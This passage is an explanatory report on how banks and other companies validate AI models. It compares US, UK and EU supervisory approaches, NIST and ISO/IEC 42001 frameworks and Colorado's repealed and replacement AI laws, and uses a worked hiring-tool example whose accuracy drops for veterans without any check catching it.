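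A more practical approach is to give the language model a task that people can check immediately. The model could extract an applicant's income from the bank statement and pass the figure to a conventional scorecard. If staff compare 300 randomly chosen figures with the original statements and find no errors, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1% for similar documents. The bank can repeat the check whenever the host changes the model. It gives up whatever else the language model might have noticed in the statement, but it can validate both the income extraction and the scorecard.

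### What supervisors and banks want

Federal supervisors have so far avoided binding rules on generative AI. In April they planned to ask for public comments "in the near future" on how banks use AI, but it is unclear whether they have done so. Examiners had nonetheless begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to a June Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October supervisors were stepping up efforts to contain the risks.

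On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) set out a framework for examiners. The name follows a recent executive order and refers to the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, not only systems that surpass people. According to the OCC (2026), riskier uses may warrant stronger controls and more independent validation, and the risk depends more on what a system can do than on how advanced it is. For example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

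Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that some principles of model risk management may still be useful for these systems. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to how quickly a model changes, how much its answers vary, and how far the bank relies on outside or continuously updated models. This flexibility reflects the problem with hosted models but leaves open how much evidence is enough.

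The framework places no obligations on banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to use it to assess themselves. It is still worth reading, because a bank's examiners may take their questions from it.

Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the state supervisors' umbrella group has released something similar, with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of which fall below the $30 billion threshold.

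Two opinion articles in the trade newspaper American Banker argue that the lack of rules does not excuse inaction. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical while the technology is changing fast, but argues that banks must still face the risks. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

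Banks can reasonably object that even diligent buyers can't get access to a supplier's weights, and that it is wasteful for 200 banks to repeat the same tests on the same model. The 2026 guidance partly addresses the second objection by allowing outside parties to validate vendor products. A shared validator could test the model once, and each bank could then test it on its own customers. This would save money, but a mistake by the validator could affect all 200 banks. The guidance asks banks to consider risks from models that share data or methods, though each bank sees only its own models.

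The first objection is weaker because a bank can choose a different model or a less demanding use. Its bargaining position may also depend on the agencies' proposed guidance on managing outside suppliers. That proposal was still open for comment in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

### Britain and the EU

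The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, takes a position closer to the 2011 American text. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The statement's five principles cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. A named senior manager should take overall responsibility.

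A bank that buys a model should satisfy itself that the validation meets its own standards, check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, and monitor the model's results on its own customers. The statement's definition of a model also includes systems with qualitative outputs, whereas the 2011 US definition required quantitative outputs. A language model that writes a credit assessment in words can count as a model under the British definition.

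The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. It adjusts some duties for banks because EU financial law already regulates how they govern themselves. Under Article 26, a bank that complies with those governance rules is treated as having met the deployer's duty to monitor the system, and it keeps the system's logs as part of the records that financial law requires. The national financial supervisor will normally enforce the Act for AI connected with the bank's financial services, so the bank should not have to explain the same model to two unrelated authorities.

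Read literally, the allowance replaces only the duty to monitor, so the deployer's other duties still apply, including the fundamental rights assessment for credit scoring. A bank that builds its own system can use its financial governance to meet much of the requirement for a provider's quality management system, but not the parts on risk management, post-market monitoring or the reporting of serious incidents.

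Much depends on what the financial supervisor expects a bank's governance to include. A bank could have a model committee, a written policy and complete minutes without ever comparing a purchased model's predictions with its own customers' repayments.

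## Voluntary frameworks and Colorado's AI law

Most American companies that build or buy AI are not supervised the way banks are. They can follow voluntary frameworks instead, and a law that Colorado passed in 2024 would have given them some legal protection for doing so. Colorado repealed that law before it took effect, but a company can still cite its use of a framework as evidence that it took care.

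Suppose a software firm sells a tool that reads job applications and predicts who would do well. A logistics company in Denver uses it to decide which applicants to interview for supervisor jobs.

### What the NIST framework covers

The main American framework is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute. It divides risk management into four functions: Govern (setting policies and responsibilities), Map (understanding the system's context and risks), Measure and Manage. An online Playbook suggests actions for each. Both the framework and the Playbook are voluntary, and NIST does not certify companies that follow them. NIST is revising the framework, partly because the White House, in a July 2025 plan, told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

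Under Measure 2.5, the company should demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, and document how far its results apply outside the conditions in which it developed the system. *Measure*, the chapter on testing in NIST's Playbook, gives "hireability" as an example of something nobody can observe directly. The software firm might use managers' past ratings as a stand-in, but it would need evidence that the high ratings went to good supervisors. NIST also suggests setting operating limits, reporting statistical uncertainty, and logging the input and configuration whenever someone uses the system outside those limits.

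Measure 2.6 covers safety. The company should stress-test the system against likely problems and beyond its known limits, recreate the conditions of past incidents, and rehearse its response to failures. The remaining risk must not exceed the risk tolerance the company sets for itself.

Measure 2.7 covers security and resilience. NIST defines resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. One suggested metric, "time-to-bypass", measures how long testers acting as attackers take to get around a safeguard. Testers should also look for gaps between the performance a company claims and its system's actual performance.

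NIST acknowledges that laboratory tests "do not directly evaluate risks and impacts in real world environments". It therefore recommends testing in conditions similar to those of actual use, recording the remaining differences, and comparing later performance with the original results.

Under Manage 3 of NIST's *Manage*, a company should keep an inventory of the outside systems and pre-trained models it relies on, test and monitor them, and stop using any that exceed its risk tolerance. Warning signs in these systems and models include sparse documentation and an erratic release schedule. Manage 4 covers monitoring after release, including databases of errors, near-misses and system changes.

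The framework prescribes no standard file, but these documents would show that a company had done the work:

| Part of the framework | Documents that would show it |
|---|---|
| Measure 2.5, validity and reliability | Test report with the operating limits, uncertainty intervals and evidence for any stand-in measure |
| Measure 2.6, safety | Stress-test results, records of rehearsals with response times, a signed decision to accept the remaining risk |
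| Measure 2.7, security and resilience | Report of the attacks tried, which of them worked and what the company fixed |
| Manage 3, outside suppliers | Inventory of models and components, the buyer's own test results, a plan for losing each supplier |
| Manage 4, monitoring after release | Monitoring readings, incident database, and a log of every change with its reason, tests and version |

The Playbook mostly doesn't specify which company should do each task. It suggests that a company disclose remaining risks and known limitations to those who acquire its system. But the software firm and the logistics company could each follow the framework while assuming the other had tested the tool on local applicants.

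### Security overlays for AI

NIST also publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for federal agencies. Many companies use it too. Since 2025, NIST has been preparing a set of overlays for AI, each a selection of those controls adapted to one kind of system.

The overlays are behind schedule. In an annotated outline from January, NIST (2026) planned five reports and expected to release drafts of the first two by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June). On 20 October, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed nothing later than the outline. Its main news that day was the project's new name, which uses the government's new term for AI. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

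The first of the five reports explains the method, and three others are for organisations that use predictive AI, generative AI or agents. The remaining report, NISTIR 8605C, is for developers. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the developers' overlay will connect the security controls to existing guidance on protecting model files and preventing misuse of powerful models.

NIST counts a company that fine-tunes a purchased model as a user rather than a developer, whereas under the EU's AI Act fine-tuning can make the company a provider. Under NIST's outline, threat analysis and quality metrics should also be consistent whether a company trains a model itself or buys it. The company chooses its own metrics and should not deploy a model that fails to meet them.

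### Applying SI-7 to a model

SI-7 is the control closest to runtime integrity. It appears in *System and Information Integrity (SI)*, from FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services. It requires an organisation to use integrity verification tools to detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information, and to act on any it finds. The organisation specifies which files to check and what action to take, among other details. Optional enhancements add checks at startup, cryptographic protection, and an automatic shutdown or restart.

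The January outline proposes SI-7 for the predictive AI overlay but does not yet explain how to apply it to models. A separate control, on baseline configuration, does count model configuration files among the things to record. For the screening tool, the two controls could work together as follows:

1. The company records the hashes of the approved weights, the code that reads applications, the configuration and the cut-off score.
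2. It compares the running files with those hashes at every startup and once a night.
3. If a file differs, the tool stops screening and alerts a named person.
4. The company replaces a hash only after someone has approved the change and the new version has passed its tests.

This would be good evidence that the software is the version the company assessed. However, a company could satisfy the wording of SI-7 by listing only the application code and leaving out the weights. If the software firm hosts the model, the logistics company can't hash the files and has to rely on the firm's checks or an attestation.

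One of NIST's use cases for the overlay, also a tool that screens job applicants, updates its model after interviews and hires. Each update changes the hash, so the company must either approve every update or exempt the model from the check, and an exemption removes most of the benefit. The company also needs to assess each update's effects before approving it, because SI-7 does not flag a harmful change that someone has authorised. NIST warns in its entry on impact analysis that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour.

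### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to manage its AI. Outside auditors can certify a company against the standard, which is not possible with the NIST framework. Unlike EN 18286, the European standard on quality management, ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

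Four of the controls in its Annex A bear most directly on robustness:

- **Verification and validation:** the organisation defines and documents its measures, and the criteria for using them.
- **Operation and monitoring:** it defines what the system needs in use, including performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support.
- **Event logs:** it decides at which stages to keep logs, and keeps them at least while the system is in use.
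- **Suppliers:** it has a process to ensure that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI.

None of these controls sets a metric or a minimum result. A company may also leave out controls if it justifies the omission in a document called the statement of applicability.

An auditor visiting the software firm would typically interview staff and examine a sample of records. The auditor might ask for the screening tool's validation report and check that the firm set its criteria, ran the test and dealt with any failure, but would not normally rerun the test on new applications. If the firm required the tool to find 60% of suitable applicants and it found 61%, the records could be in perfect order even though the tool missed 39% of those applicants.

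The certificate therefore covers how the organisation manages AI. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, requires those bodies to forbid clients from putting the certification mark on a product or using it to imply that a product conforms. A certificate also has a stated scope, which might cover one office or department. The logistics company should check that the scope includes the team that built its tool and also ask for the validation report.

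### Colorado's law as passed

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about people, including decisions on jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful differential treatment or impact. The law had no general robustness requirement, so a tool that made random errors equally often for everyone might not have breached it.

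One of the law's two kinds of legal protection was a rebuttable presumption that a developer or deployer had used reasonable care, which it gained by meeting the law's own requirements. For a deployer, those requirements included a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

The second protection was an affirmative defence. The company had to prove both that it had discovered and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it had otherwise complied with a recognised framework such as the latest version of NIST's. The reference to the latest version tied part of a discrimination law to a text that the White House has since told NIST to change.

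### What replaced it

The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but Colorado moved the date to 30 June, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. After a federal lawsuit challenged the law, Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce it over the summer. On 14 May, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the 2024 Act. Morrison Foerster (2026) states that the 2024 Act will not take effect.

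Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the change to worries about overregulation, which led to a bipartisan committee whose recommendations became the new law. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It focuses on transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

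The new law applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, so neither version is in force in early December 2026. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a pending lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the start. The suit's current status is unclear, but on 20 November *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

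The law covers technology that processes personal data and whose output materially influences a consequential decision. Zweifel-Keegan contrasts this with California's rules, which apply only when a system substantially replaces human judgement. If a manager in Denver reads every application but starts with those the tool ranks highest, the tool could fall under Colorado's law but not California's. Colorado's law also applies to organisations of any size and to nonprofits.

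The Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) lists each party's main duties. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* gives the maximum penalty.

| | SB 24-205, as passed | SB 26-189, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Reasonable care against discrimination, for developer and deployer | None |
| What the developer gives the deployer | Foreseeable and harmful uses, summary of training data, limitations, how it evaluated performance and discrimination, advice on monitoring | Intended uses, known limitations, categories of training data, instructions |
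| What the deployer keeps | Risk management programme; impact assessment every year and after a substantial modification, with metrics, limitations and monitoring | Relevant records |
| What people receive after an adverse decision | Reasons, a chance to correct data, an appeal with human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, a chance to correct data, human review on request |
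| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, up to $20,000 per violation |

Under the old law, the closest thing to a requirement for robustness evidence was the developer's duty to explain how it evaluated performance. It is unclear whether the new law's reference to "known limitations" will lead developers to disclose test results, or whether following a recognised framework still brings any legal benefit.

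Records kept under a framework might still help in a lawsuit. 葉 reports that developer and deployer share liability according to fault in cases under state anti-discrimination law. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended. The software firm's instructions and the logistics company's records would both be evidence of who was at fault. Until 2030, companies generally have 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act, unless the violation was deliberate or repeated.

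Some details depend on rules that the attorney general's office has not finished. It published drafts in August and October and held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the final rules will come only shortly before they apply. The office has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw notes that this promise is not binding. The Chamber wants at least 12 months to comply. It represents companies that would benefit from the extra time, but a business can hardly design its records around rules it hasn't seen.

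### Every step followed, and the tool still fails

Suppose the software firm and the logistics company do everything the frameworks suggest. Before testing, the firm decides that the tool must select at least 75% of suitable applicants. A panel of experienced managers reads 1,000 past applications and judges 500 of the applicants suitable. The tool selects 410 of those 500, or 82%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 85%. It also performs well when applications contain spelling mistakes or lack dates. The firm documents all this and has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

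The logistics company checks the hashes every night. It also tracks the share of applicants the tool selects, and it interviews everyone selected to see how many are suitable.

A year later, a nearby army base closes. Of the next 1,000 applicants, 200 are veterans, and half of those are suitable. Many have run supply depots, but they describe their work in military ranks and unit names that rarely appear in the training data, so the tool treats them as having no relevant experience.

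| | Original test | After the base closes |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Suitable applicants selected | 410 (82%) | 358 (72%) |
| Suitable veterans selected | Not measured | 30 of 100 |
| All applicants selected | 460 | 401 |
| Selected applicants who are suitable | 89% | 89% |

The tool now misses its 75% target, but the company can't see this because it never interviews the people the tool rejects. The people it does interview are as good as before. The share selected has fallen from 46% to 40%. This gives a population stability index (a drift measure common in credit scoring) of about 0.014, far below the usual warning level of 0.1. The hashes match because nobody has altered the software.

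The company might have found the problem by checking inputs. NIST suggests comparing "new input or output data" with the test conditions, and the company compared only outputs. A count of job titles missing from the training data would have risen sharply. Both checks fit the same line of the Playbook, so companies can document the same step whether or not their check would catch this fault.

The company could also have read a random sample of rejected applications. In a sample of 100, it would have found about 24 suitable people, compared with about 17 before the base closed. The increase might be chance, but whoever read the applications would have noticed that about half of the 24 had been in the army.

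SB 24-205 listed veteran status among the characteristics it protected. If both companies had met its requirements, the attorney general would have had to rebut the presumption that they had used reasonable care. The affirmative defence would have been available only after one of them had found and fixed the fault.

Under either law, the fault might be discovered when rejected applicants ask for a person to review the decision. Suppose a tenth of the suitable applicants whom the tool rejected ask for a review, and the reviewer recognises that they are all suitable. About seven of the 14 successful requests would come from veterans. If the tool treated veterans like everyone else, they would account for about a fifth of its mistakes, and the chance of seeing seven or more veterans among the 14 would be about 1%. That would justify an investigation, but someone would have to count and compare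 the successful requests to notice the pattern.

### Is a framework good evidence of care?

Whether a company was careful depends on what it did, not on how well its tool works, which is partly luck. The natural evidence of care is therefore dated records of what the company tested, what it found and what it decided. These records are also quick to inspect, since an attorney general's office with a few technical staff could read a hundred test reports in the time it would take to repeat one test properly. In the Denver case, a good file would also help investigators by showing that the original test did not measure results for veterans.

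One objection to voluntary frameworks is that a company can follow one without learning much about its system. NIST tells organisations that they may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions from the Playbook and the overlays as apply to them. The company also sets its own risk tolerance, metrics and limits, so it is unlikely to fail by its own standards. If a law then rewards complete documentation, the company has a reason to spend its money on documents and as little as possible on difficult tests.

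The objection shows decisively that complying with a framework is not evidence that a system is robust. The Denver tool rejects 70% of suitable veterans, yet an auditor would find all its documents in place. The objection is weaker against treating compliance as evidence of care, though much depends on what the documents contain. A statement such as "We have a procedure for validating models" shows almost nothing. "Version 3.2 selected 410 of 500 suitable applicants, of whom four had military careers" describes both the process and the performance, and the logistics company would have seen from it that the test revealed little about veterans.

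A court or regulator could therefore give credit for following a framework only when the file contains test results: the version tested, the threshold and the date it was set, the measured performance with its uncertainty, and the groups or conditions with too few cases to judge. They should also consider who reviewed the test. NIST recommends involving independent assessors or experts who were not front-line developers of the system. Someone who had recruited for the logistics company, for example, might have thought of the army base.

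NIST is moving partway towards performance evidence. In August 2026 it published a draft of the TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation), a four-stage method for designing evaluations that suit an organisation's own aims. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts the framework with one-size-fits-all tests. The organisation would still choose what to test, so a firm that had never thought about veterans could leave them out again. The logistics company could reduce that risk by supplying a few hundred of its own recent applications for the test, including some the tool had rejected, and repeating the test whenever the local job market changes.
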